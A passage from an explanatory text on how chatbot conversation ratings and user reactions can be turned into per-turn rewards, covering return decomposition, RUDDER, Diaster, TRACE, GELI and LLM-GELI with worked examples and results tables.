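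### What the user does next

A user's next action is cheaper evidence about a single response than an expert's label. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (Kachuee, Yuan et al., 2020) gives typical examples from Alexa. One user says "play clock", the assistant can't find the song, and the user says "play clocks". Another asks to call Christina, the assistant starts calling Chris, and the user interrupts with "stop". Annotators marked the assistant's response as a failure in both cases.

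Interruptions and failed requests don't always mean that the user is dissatisfied, so a rule that penalised all of them would misjudge some turns. In an example from Bodigutla and colleagues, a user interrupts music to cancel an appointment, although the assistant had played what the user asked for. In another example, from Kachuee and colleagues, the assistant explains that it can't call the requested number, the user thanks it, and the annotators count the response as satisfactory.

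Ghazarian and colleagues used the sentiment of the next utterance as a training label. Their model, a version of the language model BERT, reads the conversation up to a response and predicts a number for the response:

$$q_t=s_{t+1}+e_{t+1}$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the sentiment of the user's next utterance, from −3 to 3, and $e_{t+1}$ is 0 if that utterance ends the conversation and 1 otherwise. A user who answers in an irritated tone but continues the conversation might produce a label of −1.97 + 1 = −0.97. The training set had 6,215 conversations and no expert labels. The table compares how well scores from this model and others correlate with human ratings of single responses.

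| Training signal | Real users, speech | Paid testers, speech | Written chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert turn labels (500 conversations) | 0.29 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Next sentiment | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Next sentiment and stopping | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Conversation scores copied to turns (Predictive Engagement) | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.11 |

The sentiment labels did about as well as expert labels overall, and better outside the setting where the experts had worked. All the correlations are low. The classifier in the last row, which was trained mainly on copied engagement scores, failed. This is some evidence against copying, but that classifier came from a different collection of chats and measured engagement rather than appropriateness.

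Both parts of the label have weaknesses as a reward. Every conversation in this data ended with a request to stop, so the last response loses a point however good it was. The length labels for the Chai app have the same problem. When the researchers tried to judge sentiment from text alone, a plain "no" in reply to a question was classed as negative, which would penalise the assistant for asking. Rewarding sentiment also favours responses that please users immediately over those that help them later.

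### Scoring a response before the user reacts

A reward model has to score responses that no user has replied to yet. The Alexa models of 2019 and 2020 can't do this directly, because their inputs include the similarity and the time between a user's request and the next one. The forward-reading LSTM from Bodigutla and colleagues also needs the user's next request to score a turn, though they describe it as suitable for improving a dialogue system online.

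The solution is to use the reaction only as a training label. *What is wrong with you?* does this with a model that reads no further than the response. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) tries two other methods, in which a model generates the user's likely next utterance or feedback and a classifier judges its sentiment. *A Transformer-Based User Satisfaction Prediction for Proactive Interaction Mechanism in DuerOS* (2022), about the assistant made by the Chinese company Baidu, uses separate models for labelling and prediction. A simple linear model estimates satisfaction with past responses from what users said and did afterwards, and its estimates become the labels for a larger model that scores candidate responses in advance. The larger model is therefore trained on any mistakes the linear model makes in interpreting users' behaviour.

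### Pretraining on unlabelled conversations

Kachuee and colleagues reduced the need for expert labels in a different way. Annotators had judged one turn in each of about 891,000 conversations, and about twice as many conversations had no labels. The labeled conversations covered more than 1,500 applications made by outside developers, many with fewer than ten examples, and satisfactory turns outnumbered failures by more than 20 to 1.

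The researchers first trained a network to tell real conversations from scrambled ones. To scramble a batch, they kept the surrounding turns and swapped either the requests or the responses between conversations, so that "play" might get the answer "the time is 12:55 pm". This taught the network which requests and responses belong together. They then trained it on the labelled turns. It needed far fewer labels to reach a given accuracy than a network without this pretraining. On applications absent from the training data, it was more accurate even when both networks had all the labels.

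The pretraining teaches a model to recognise plausible exchanges, which is only loosely related to recognising good ones. "Sorry, I cannot find the song" is a plausible reply to a request for a song, but it is still a failure. The pretraining therefore can't replace turn labels, and it doesn't use the conversation ratings.

### Patience as a budget

Li, Park and colleagues (2021), in *DEUS*, inferred turn scores without any turn labels by making a stronger assumption about users. A user starts with a budget of patience that depends on the task, and every response uses some of it. The user leaves when the task is done or the budget has run out. The method learns two functions, the budget $b(\text{goal})$ and the score $f(s_t,a_t)$ of each response, which is always negative. In a conversation of *T* turns, they must satisfy

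$$b+\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(s_t,a_t)\;\begin{cases}\ge 0 & \text{if the task succeeded}\\ <0 & \text{if it failed}\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad b+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}f(s_t,a_t)>0$$

The left-hand condition uses only the outcome. The right-hand condition requires that the user still had some patience before the last turn, since otherwise they would have left sooner. For a failed conversation, the two together imply that patience ran out at the last response. Suppose a user gives up on a restaurant booking after three responses. Scores of −1, −1 and −2 fit a patience budget of 3, while −2, −2 and −1 do not, because the budget would already have run out at the second response. But −0.5, −2 and −1 also fit, so the conditions still allow many different splits.

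The conditions also don't determine the scale of the scores, because they still hold if the budget and every score are doubled. Li and colleagues set the scale by requiring every response to score at least some minimum value, which they have to choose.

They tested the method on simulated users whose true scores they knew. One user disliked responses that asked for or gave several pieces of information, so a response with *n* pieces scored −*n* − 1. With the minimum penalty set to its true value of 1, the method estimated true scores of −1, −3 and −5 as −1.04, −2.96 and −4.62. With the minimum set to 0.5, the estimates were roughly half as large but stayed in proportion. Dropping the condition on the last turn made the estimates much worse, and a true score of −3 was estimated as −4.56.

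Li and colleagues also retrained the dialogue system on the inferred scores. The original system, built for a user who cared only about finishing quickly, succeeded 87.9% of the time with that user but 11.1% with the new one. Retraining raised success with the new user to 40.5%. They then simulated a user who also leaves when the remaining work seems to require too much effort. Retraining with a model of that behaviour raised success from 7.6% to 31.8%, compared with 26.7% for the simpler patience model. These are large improvements for a method that learns only from outcomes, but the simulated users behaved as the method assumes, and their scores followed a simple formula.

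The test on real people was much weaker. Li and colleagues used 1,500 conversations between paid workers and competing dialogue systems. The inferred remaining budget had a reported correlation of 0.92 with the workers' ratings of how appropriate the responses were. Nobody had labelled the turns, so the scores of individual responses could not be checked. Some successful conversations ended with no budget left, which the assumption rules out. Li and colleagues suggest that paid workers may not lose patience as ordinary users do, since they earn money by continuing.

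Because every score is negative, a policy trained on the scores alone would get a higher total reward by ending conversations early. It needs a separate reward for completing the task.

### Rubrics written by language models

Large language models have since removed much of the work of designing features. In 2024, Lin, Neville and colleagues introduced SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics). A language model reads conversations labeled for satisfaction and lists the signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what the users said. It condenses these into a rubric and scores new conversations against it. The researchers found SPUR more accurate than methods that feed numerical encodings of the text to a classifier, and engineers can read the rubric to see why a conversation scored badly.

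A rubric item such as a user repeating a question can point an engineer to a particular turn, much as the rephrasing feature did for Alexa. But SPUR both learns from and scores whole conversations. Turning its findings into turn rewards requires assigning each sign of satisfaction to the response that caused it, and a user's complaint may come several turns after the mistake.

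## Learning turn rewards that add up to the score

*Return decomposition* trains a reward model whose turn rewards sum to the conversation score. If conversation *k* has score $R_k$ and $T_k$ responses, the least-squares version minimises

$$\sum_k\Big(R_k-\sum_{t=1}^{T_k} r_\theta(s_{k,t},a_{k,t})\Big)^2$$

Su and colleagues trained the hints for their telephone systems with this loss. It is similar to the loss for copied labels, except that return decomposition compares the total of the turn rewards with the score, instead of comparing each reward with it.

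If the network currently gives the three responses in the ticket conversation rewards of 2, 3 and 1, their total is 6, which is 3 below the conversation's score. Training then pushes all three rewards up equally hard, because each counts equally towards the total. The network can learn to reward the clarifying question and the sign-off differently only from other conversations that contain one kind of response without the other.

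### How fitting the total divides the credit

Take 100 conversations in which users care only about whether the answer was right, but usually exchange farewells after a right one:

| Answer | Farewell? | Conversations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 40 | 9 |
| Right | No | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong | Yes | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | No | 40 | 4 |

Copying gives the farewell the average score of the conversations that contain it, which is 8. Least squares gives 9 to a right answer, 4 to a wrong one and 0 to the farewell, and these rewards fit every score exactly. Without the 20 conversations that break the usual pattern, the scores could not determine how to divide the credit between the right answer and the farewell.

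Least squares does not remove the confounding caused by hard requests. If users with hopeless problems give a 3 whatever the assistant does, the rewards in their conversations are fitted to total 3, which lowers the reward for responses that are common in those conversations, such as clarifying questions. One remedy is to add a term $b(s_1)$ that depends only on the user's opening message, so that this term, rather than the rewards for the responses, can account for the difficulty of the request.

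Rewards that hardly vary can also fit the scores well. If every conversation has ten turns and users give only 8s and 9s, a model that assigns 0.85 to every turn is always within half a point of the score, but it is useless for training. A small loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about turns. It helps to subtract the average score before fitting and to report how much better the model does than a constant prediction. When conversations differ in length, a constant positive reward also predicts higher scores for longer conversations, so it can pick up a correlation with length that is unrelated to response quality.

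### Estimating the total from a few turns

The loss needs a reward for every turn before it can use a single score. This was a problem for Ren and colleagues, whose simulated robots take up to 1,000 steps per episode. Their method, *randomized return decomposition*, draws *K* of the *T* steps at random and scales up their sum:

$$\hat R=\frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I} r_\theta(s_t,a_t)$$

Here *I* is the set of turns drawn. For example, a ten-turn conversation has a score of 9, and the reward model currently assigns its turns 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 1. These rewards total 8, so the true squared error is 1. With *K* = 2, we draw two turns and multiply the sum of their rewards by 5.

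| Turns drawn | Their rewards | Estimated total | Squared error | Squared error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 2 and 3 | 25 | 256 | 236 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 and 2 | 10 | 1 | −79 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| Average of all 45 pairs | | 8 | 43.7 | 1 |

The estimated total is right on average, but the squared error is far too large, because squaring turns the random scatter of the estimates into extra loss. Ren and colleagues show that the excess is

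$$T^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(r)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)$$

where Var(*r*) is the variance of the turn rewards within the conversation. Here it is 100 × 0.96 × 0.44, or about 42.7. The correction subtracts an unbiased estimate of this excess, calculated from the turns drawn. For two turns out of ten, the estimate is 20 times the squared difference between their rewards, which gives the last column. Single corrected values can be negative, but their average is the true error.

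Without the correction, training can lower the loss by making the rewards within a conversation more alike, since equal rewards have no variance. The last factor in the formula sets how strong this effect is. For a ten-turn conversation, the factor is 1 at *K* = 1, where the method amounts to giving each turn the score divided by the conversation's length. It falls to 0.44 at *K* = 2 and 0.11 at *K* = 5, and reaches zero when the sample includes all ten turns.

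Ren and colleagues found that the uncorrected version worked better on most of their robot tasks, and they recommend it. They see the pull towards equal rewards as a useful restriction on a problem with too many solutions. But a running robot covers some distance at nearly every step, so similar rewards are close to the truth. In a conversation ruined by one wrong refund rule, the true rewards are far from equal. They also drew 64 steps out of 1,000, which makes the last factor about 0.015. With two turns drawn out of ten, the pull is about 30 times as strong for rewards that vary by the same proportion.

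Sampling is unnecessary for most conversations. A language model can output a reward at the end of each response as it reads the transcript, so computing the exact total takes about as much compute as reading the transcript once. Sampling is useful when the transcript is too long to fit in memory, or when the reward model reads each response separately.

### Rewarding each turn for the change in the predicted score

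A *difference method* predicts the final score after every response and rewards each response by the change in that prediction. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues developed the idea in *RUDDER* (2019) for games and other tasks with delayed rewards. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, to predict the final score at every step of an episode.

Let $V_t$ be the prefix value after response *t*, and $V_0$ the value after the user's opening message. To learn these values, a network reads each conversation and minimises the sum of $(R-V_t)^2$ over its turns. This is the same loss as for copied labels with the full history. The new step is the subtraction:

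$$r_t=V_t-V_{t-1}$$

In the ticket conversation, suppose the assistant often fails at this kind of request, so the expected score starts low.

| Point in the conversation | Prefix value | Turn reward |
|---|---|---|
| After the user's opening question | 2 | |
| After response (a), which asks for the ticket type | 4 | 2 |
| After response (b), which gives the right rule | 9 | 5 |
| After response (c), the sign-off | 9 | 0 |

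The rewards sum to 7, which is the score of 9 minus the starting value of 2. This holds for any prefix values, because the intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_t-V_{t-1}\big)=V_T-V_0$$

Because the sum *telescopes*, an assistant can't raise its total by adding turns that achieve nothing. Adding the starting value $V_0$ to the first reward gives (4, 5, 0), which sums to 9. This doesn't affect training, because $V_0$ is the same for every possible first response.

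When the network's final prediction differs from the actual score, the turn rewards don't add up to that score. Arjona-Medina and colleagues correct this by adding the difference as an extra reward after the last step. For example, if the network ends on 8.5 and the user gives a 9, the extra reward is 0.5.

### Why one-response training then works

A prefix value is an average over everything that may still happen. If we average the next prefix value over the user's possible replies and the assistant's possible responses, we get the current one back:

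$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t\big]=V_t$$

The expected next reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t\big]-V_t=0$$

and the same argument applies to every later turn. Once the assistant has written a response, the later rewards are as likely to add to the total as to subtract from it, in the sense that they average zero.

We can check this with the ticket conversation. Suppose that after asking for the ticket type, the assistant gives the right rule one time in three, for a prefix value of 9, and otherwise gives a wrong one, for a value of 1.5. The average is 4, as in the table. The right rule earns +5 and a wrong one −2.5, which average zero at those frequencies. Suppose also that the assistant asks for the ticket type one time in three and otherwise guesses it, and that guessing has a value of 1. The starting value is then 2,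 so asking earns +2 and guessing −1, which also average zero.

One-response training ignores later rewards, which does no harm here. It favours asking over guessing and the right rule over a wrong one, and these choices maximise the expected score. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also proved the converse, that for a given policy the expected future reward is zero only if the rewards are, on average, differences between consecutive prefix values.

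So the right split depends on what the assistant usually does next. In the earlier comparison of four splits, the assistant always found the correct rule after asking, so the prefix value was already 9 after the question, and a difference method would have given the answer no reward. Here the assistant usually fails even after asking, so the answer should get more reward than the question.

The change from $V_1$ to $V_2$ also includes the effect of the user's reply between the two responses. If the user reveals that she has a type of ticket the assistant handles badly, the expected score may fall from 4 to 2 before the assistant writes anything. A good answer that raises it to 3 then gets a reward of −1. The ranking of possible answers is still correct, because the same loss of 2 applies to all of them. But an engineer looking for bad answers would be misled, and the variation from users'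 replies makes training noisier. Predicting the score again just after the user's message solves this, because the response can then be rewarded only for the change in expected score after that point.

### How well the method worked on games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on 52 Atari video games, by adding it to a standard learning algorithm. It learned faster than the algorithm alone on 32 of the games and reached a higher final score on 29. That is a modest advantage over the whole collection. They then selected four games in which the reward arrives long after the action that earned it:

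| Game | Delay in frames | Score with RUDDER | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 192 | 56 |
| Solaris | 122 | 1,827 | 616 |
| Venture | 150 | 1,350 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 4,770 | 1,616 |

These gains are large and are averaged over three runs per game. Other researchers had less success with the method on simulated robots. Ren and colleagues found that randomized return decomposition generally did better, and they note that predicting a distant score is hard and requires episodes from the current policy.

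### Where prefix values go wrong

Each reward is the difference between two predictions, so even small prediction errors matter. If each prefix value has an independent error of about 0.5, the error in the reward is about 0.7, which is larger than the true effect of most single responses in a long conversation. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn of such spurious rewards. They preferred an LSTM to a network that processes each step separately, because an LSTM carries its memory forward and its errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar and cancel. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error in the reward falls to about 0.2.

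A predictor can also respond to signs of success instead of its causes. It may be unable to check whether the refund rule in response (b) is correct, and raise its prediction only when the user says thank you. The prefix values might then be 2, 4, 6 and 9, which gives rewards of 2, 2 and 3, with the largest for the sign-off. With a separate prediction after the user's message, the sign-off no longer gets the last 3 points, but neither does the answer that earned the thanks. Apologies tend to follow mistakes, so a network that has learned this may lower its prediction whenever the assistant apologises, and the policy then learns not to apologise.

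Zhang draws a general distinction between what predicts an outcome and what contributes to it, and treats the outputs of such networks as proxies until someone has checked them against real interventions. He also proves that a text-only record can leave even the sign of an effect unknown. Suppose an assistant sees the customer's account and offers a voucher to exactly the half of customers whom the company has flagged as unhappy, and every customer rates the conversation good. If the flagged customers would have rated it bad without a voucher, and the others would not have minded getting one, then vouchers help on average. If the flagged customers would have been content anyway, and a voucher would have annoyed the others, then vouchers do harm. The transcripts and ratings are identical in both cases. Giving the reward model the account data would not show which case is true, because no flagged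 customer went without a voucher and no other customer got one. The company would also need conversations in which the assistant did the opposite, for example by offering or withholding some vouchers at random.

The values also depend on the policy that produced the conversations. Suppose that guessing the ticket type leads to an average score of 5, and asking leads to 4 because the assistant usually garbles the rule afterwards. Asking then gets a lower reward than guessing, so training makes it rarer, even though an assistant that had learned to state the rule correctly would get a 9 by asking. Training may teach the assistant the rule at the same time, but the old rewards still discourage asking. RUDDER keeps updating its predictor as the policy changes, but a company doing the same would need a new batch of user ratings for each update.

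Whole-conversation training can avoid this difficulty when the true score is available. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that even a poor redistribution then leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof relies on an extra reward at the end that corrects the total to match the true score. A game supplies that score for every new episode, whereas a chat model in training mostly writes conversations that no user has rated. Without a rating, the total can't be corrected and remains $V_T-V_0$, whatever the network predicts.

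### Scoring the two parts of a conversation

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, looked for a middle course between fitting a reward for every step and predicting the whole score. Their method, Diaster, learns a function *F* that gives a value to any stretch of an episode. If we cut the episode at any point, the values of the two parts should add up to the score. For each training example, the method draws a random cut *c* and minimises

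$$\big(F(\text{turns }1\text{ to }c)+F(\text{turns }c+1\text{ to }T)-R\big)^2$$

The reward of a turn is the increase in *F* when we add that turn to the conversation so far. In the ticket conversation, if we cut after (a), *F* might give 2 to (a) and 7 to (b) and (c) together. If we cut after (b), it might give 9 to (a) and (b) together and 0 to (c). The scores add up to 9 either way, and the turn rewards are 2, 7 and 0.

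*F* measures how much of the score the first part of the conversation has already earned, whereas a prefix value also includes what will probably follow. The two can differ widely after a clarifying question, which earns little by itself but makes a good answer more likely. The expected sum of Diaster's later rewards is therefore not zero. Lin and colleagues show that optimising the sum of the current and later rewards leads to nearly the best policy, so Diaster's rewards suit training on whole conversations rather than single responses.

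In tests on four simulated robot tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, Diaster did best with one or five cuts and badly with either no cuts or a cut at every step. With no cuts, *F* only learns to score complete episodes, and nothing trains it to divide the score sensibly. With a cut at every step, the method becomes ordinary least squares. Across seven tasks, Diaster beat RUDDER every time. It learned faster than randomized return decomposition on most of them but did slightly worse on one.

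These results may not carry over to conversations. *F* has to value the later part of a conversation without seeing the earlier part, and it is hard to judge whether a refund rule was followed if the ticket type appears only in the part that was cut off. A robot's position and speed, by contrast, fully describe its situation at any moment. Lin and colleagues also assume that the score is a sum of step rewards, as it was in all their tasks.

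### Using a known answer in place of a predictor

Two 2026 methods apply the difference idea to language models without training a predictor. Both measure progress by the model's own probability of producing a known correct answer.

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) divides the reasoning that a model writes before its answer to a maths problem into segments. After each segment, it calculates two probabilities: that the model would give the reference answer if it stopped there, and that it would write out the reference solution. A segment's share of the reward is based on how much these probabilities rise over that segment. This takes 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as ordinary training, but much less than sampling many complete solutions from every intermediate point.

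Training a four-billion-parameter model with these shares beat ordinary GRPO by between 2 and 6 percentage points on four of five sets of maths problems, and lost by about 2 points on the fifth. The largest gain, from 85.0% to 90.8%, was on a 2024 competition with 30 problems. With eight attempts at each problem, that is about 14 more correct answers out of 240, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

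Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents that answer difficult questions by searching and opening documents over as many as 60 turns. Before and after each action, a frozen copy of the original model calculates the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer, given everything the agent has found so far. The *gap* $d_k$ is the negative of this number plus a small constant, and it shrinks as the answer becomes easier to predict. The reward for an action is

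$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

If opening a document reduces the gap from 5 to 1, the reward is log 5, or 1.61. Halving the gap gives a reward of 0.69, whether it falls from 5 to 2.5 or from 0.2 to 0.1. The rewards telescope, as in RUDDER, so repeated searches that find nothing don't increase the total.

A search that lists the right document gets almost no reward at first, because the evidence appears only when the agent opens the document. Tao and colleagues give each turn a weighted average of its own reward and those of the next two turns, with weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8 to 0.64. In the middle of a long task, the 1.61 for opening the document is split into 0.66 for that turn, 0.53 for the search before it, and 0.42 for the turn before the search, whatever that turn did. After this averaging, the rewards no longer telescope exactly. Applied to conversations, the same method would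 credit part of the rise after a user's thanks to the answer that prompted them, and part to the turns before that answer.

The agents learned from both these rewards and the usual GRPO credit for a correct final answer. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on BrowseComp-Plus, a test in which agents search a fixed collection of documents.

| Model | Before training | GRPO alone | TRACE |
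|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 30 billion parameters | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding the final answer alone, and the turn rewards added about six points. TRACE also beat GRPO on three tests that use the open web, at both model sizes. Using the plain change in log-probability as the reward raised the smaller model's score only to 32.4. Looking too far ahead lowered the score, and the longest window that Tao and colleagues tried gave 28.9, which is below GRPO without turn rewards. Each comparison rests on a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

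Neither method can start from a conversation rating, because a rating of 9 doesn't provide any text whose probability a model could track. Ielanskyi and colleagues need a reference answer or an earlier correct answer from the model, and preferably a full solution. Their estimate also undervalues progress towards good solutions that differ from the reference. They argue that this problem is rare in mathematics, but there are usually many good ways to help a user. Tao and colleagues say it is unclear whether their measure would work for open-ended assistants that have to satisfy loosely specified preferences. It could suit a narrower case such as the ticket conversation, where the company knows the correct refund rule, but it would miss anything that affected the user's rating other than progress towards that rule.

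## Guiding the split with listener reactions or a language model

A rating of a whole conversation doesn't show which turns led to it, but a recording provides more evidence. A listener may smile at one remark and look away during another, and someone who reads the transcript can often guess which remarks went well. Two linked studies tried these two kinds of evidence on CANDOR, the collection of 1,656 video conversations that Lee and colleagues used. The first study used the listener's facial expressions to guide how the rating was split among turns. In the second, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, a language model split the rating.

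The conversations averaged 159 turns. Each participant gave a single rating of how positive they had felt, and more than three quarters of the ratings were 70 or higher out of 100.

### Adding the listener's face to the loss

Lee and colleagues call their method GELI, for "global explicit" feedback (the rating) and "local implicit" feedback (the listener's reactions). For one conversation with rating *R*, the reward model minimises

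$$\lambda\Big(R-\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2+(1-\lambda)\sum_t\big(y_t-r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)^2$$

The first term is the least-squares loss of return decomposition. The researchers estimated it from a sample of turns, using randomized return decomposition. In the second term, $y_t$ is 1 if an image classifier labeled the listener's reaction to the remark as happy, and 0 otherwise. About 40% of the classifier's labels were "happy". The weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

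The reward model, a small language model with 406 million parameters, reads only the text. The listener's facial reactions serve as training labels, so the model can later score a chatbot's replies without seeing a face.

The second term settles the split that the rating leaves open, and we can work out how. If the rewards could take any values, setting the derivative of the loss to zero would give

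$$r_t=y_t+c,\qquad c=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\Big(R-\sum_t r_t\Big)$$

The number *c* is the same for every turn in the conversation. Suppose a listener smiles at 64 of 160 remarks and gives a rating of 78. If λ is close to 1, the rewards must add up to 78. The smiles account for 64 points, and the other 14 are shared equally among all 160 remarks, at about 0.09 each. A remark that drew a smile gets 1.09 and any other remark gets 0.09. The rating shifts every turn by the same amount, so the differences between turns come only from the smiles.

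A real reward model can't reproduce these values, because it must give similar numbers to similar texts. The ratings can therefore still influence the split when some kinds of remark are more common in higher-rated conversations. But the training set had only 500 rated conversations, while every remark in them had a facial label.

The two signals also need similar scales. A rating of 78 spread over 159 turns is about 0.5 per turn, which is within the range of the facial labels. A rating on a five-star scale would give at most 0.03 per turn, and the two terms would conflict unless one was rescaled.

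### How well the rewards fit

Lee and colleagues tested the reward models on 50 other conversations. The first column of figures in the table is the mean squared error between the rating and the sum of the turn rewards. The second is the average reward of remarks that drew a happy face minus the average reward of all other remarks.

| Reward model | Error in the rating | Difference for happy faces |
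|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the average rating | 245.5 | 0.000 |
| IRCR | 394.0 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | 285.7 | 0.003 |
| Randomized decomposition | 172.2 | 0.007 |
| Sentiment of the words only | 825.3 | 0.010 |
| Facial labels only | 1,546.2 | 0.256 |
| IRCR with facial labels | 722.7 | 0.392 |
| RUDDER with facial labels | 623.9 | 0.030 |
| GELI (randomized decomposition with facial labels) | 176.9 | 0.063 |

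Always guessing the average misses a listener's rating by about 16 points, and randomized decomposition misses by about 13. Randomized decomposition explains roughly 30% of the variation in ratings and GELI explains 28%, so adding the listener's facial reactions reduced accuracy very little. RUDDER did worse than guessing the average. IRCR did worse still, but this test is unfair to it because IRCR averages rescaled scores and isn't designed to produce rewards that add up to the conversation's rating.

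The second column is harder to interpret. The researchers asked people to read a conversation up to a given remark and judge whether the remark would make the listener feel positive. Their judgements differed by only 0.087, or about nine percentage points, between remarks that had drawn a happy face and the rest. Either the text reveals little about how the listener received a remark, or people on video calls often smile for other reasons, such as politeness. The facial labels alone produced a difference about three times as large as the readers' own, so a larger value isn't necessarily better.

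GELI's value of 0.063 is closest to the readers' figure. But GELI learned from the same kind of facial label that this column measures, so a positive value mainly shows that the training worked and gives no independent evidence that the rewards identify good remarks.

### Ratings of the trained chatbots

Lee and colleagues then trained one chatbot on each set of rewards, starting each time from the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They showed crowd workers part of a recorded conversation and several possible next replies, one from each chatbot and one from the real speaker. The workers marked every reply that met a criterion. The table shows the percentage of 300 cases in which each source's reply met it.

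| Criterion | Real speaker | Untrained | Decomposition alone | Face alone | GELI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would talk to it again | 17 | 28 | 11 | 26 | 42 |
| Makes the user feel positive | 16 | 27 | 16 | 25 | 44 |
| Emotional connection | 16 | 31 | 21 | 23 | 40 |
| Interesting | 17 | 24 | 18 | 19 | 38 |
| Specific to what the user said | 83 | 77 | 69 | 68 | 80 |
| Makes sense | 85 | 80 | 69 | 90 | 81 |

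Decomposition alone predicted the ratings with the lowest error but made the chatbot worse on all eight criteria in the study. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the low variance of its rewards, which was 0.023, compared with 0.078 for GELI. A nearly constant reward gives the policy little information about which replies are better. Training also normalised the rewards, which probably magnified small differences that were mostly noise. In one example, the chatbot trained this way wrote a reply with little content and many fillers such as "like" and "totally".

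GELI beat the untrained chatbot by 14 points on whether workers would talk to it again and by 18 on positivity. These gains are large, but they come from one training run per method. The study's standard deviations measure variation between three groups of 100 test cases, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. On SODA, a set of conversations generated by GPT-3.5, GELI led the untrained chatbot by only 4 points on willingness to talk again (70% against 66%), which is within the variation between groups.

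The results for the real speakers' replies are a reason for caution about the test. Most of the CANDOR participants enjoyed their conversations, yet the workers chose the real replies less often than the untrained chatbot's on every social criterion. Real speech is full of "uh huh" and "yeah", which help a conversation along but look weak in a transcript. The workers also judged one reply at a time, whereas GELI decomposes a rating of how someone felt after a whole conversation. Nobody held a whole conversation with a trained chatbot and then gave such a rating.

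Lee and colleagues also list a "GELI score" for each chatbot, apparently the average reward from GELI's own reward model. The chatbot trained on decomposition alone scored higher than the untrained one (0.507 versus 0.493), although the workers preferred the untrained one throughout.

### Letting a language model divide the rating

GELI relies on a hand-written rule that scores a happy face as 1 and any other face as 0. The follow-up method, LLM-GELI, replaces this rule with the judgement of a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The prompt contains the full conversation, the listener's rating, and an explanation that the rating measures how positive or negative the listener felt. It instructs the model to redistribute the rating across the speaker's remarks by giving each important remark a positive, negative or zero value, with the values adding up to the rating.

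One version of the method uses only the transcript. The other adds a written description of how the listener behaved during each remark, based on measurements of pitch, loudness, gaze, nodding, smiling and facial emotion. In both versions, the researchers then trained the same small text-only reward model as in GELI to reproduce the language model's numbers, using 360 conversations for training and 40 for testing.

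In one example, a speaker asks, "So um are you done with school? have you finished college?" GELI and the transcript-only version gave the question a neutral or slightly positive reward, while the version with the listener's behaviour gave it a clearly negative one. The researchers attribute the negative reward to signs of discomfort. It may be right for this listener, but the final reward model has no access to those signs, so it may learn that such questions are bad in general.

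The squared error in the predicted rating fell to 25.0 with the transcript alone and 24.3 with the listener's behaviour, compared with 176.9 for GELI. That means a typical miss of about five points on a 100-point scale and would account for about 90% of the variation in ratings. This is surprisingly good because the small model has to predict the rating of a new conversation from its text, whereas the language model's numbers add up to the rating because its prompt includes the rating. The error would also be low if the test ratings had influenced the small model's predictions. The figures for the older methods match those in the first study to the last decimal, although that study tested on 50 conversations instead of 40, so the comparison may not use the same conversations.

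The difference in reward between remarks with and without a happy face was −0.001 for the transcript-only version and 0.012 for the other. The researchers call the second figure non-trivial, but it is about a fifth of GELI's and close to the 0.007 of randomized decomposition. The low error shows that the rewards add up to the right total, but not whether the model credited the right remarks. A small difference doesn't prove that the credit is wrong, since smiles are an imperfect sign of what the listener enjoyed.

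The researchers trained new chatbots on these rewards and repeated the comparison with crowd workers, this time offering eight replies. They also used ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations between people. The table shows the percentage of cases where workers marked each chatbot's reply.

| Conversations and criterion | Untrained | Decomposition alone | GELI | LLM-GELI, transcript | LLM-GELI, with behaviour |
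|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDOR: would talk to it again | 16 | 2 | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| CANDOR: emotional connection | 21 | 3 | 27 | 24 | 25 |
| CANDOR: interesting | 9 | 3 | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| CANDOR: makes sense | 94 | 69 | 87 | 94 | 95 |
| SODA: would talk to it again | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| ESConv: would talk to it again | 17 | 12 | 31 | 31 | 40 |
| ESConv: makes sense | 92 | 62 | 92 | 83 | 77 |

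On CANDOR, GELI still scored highest on emotional connection, positivity and willingness to talk again, though its lead over LLM-GELI is within the variation between groups. LLM-GELI's clearest advantage there was in how often its replies made sense. On SODA, the transcript-only version did slightly worse than the untrained chatbot on several criteria, including willingness to talk again. On ESConv, the version with the listener's behaviour was well ahead on willingness to talk again, but its replies made sense 15 points less often than the untrained chatbot's. Each result comes from a single training run.

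The language model did about as well as the hand-written facial rule and saved the researchers the work of designing one, but these results do not show that it located the good remarks more accurately.

### Crediting utterances in role-played negotiations

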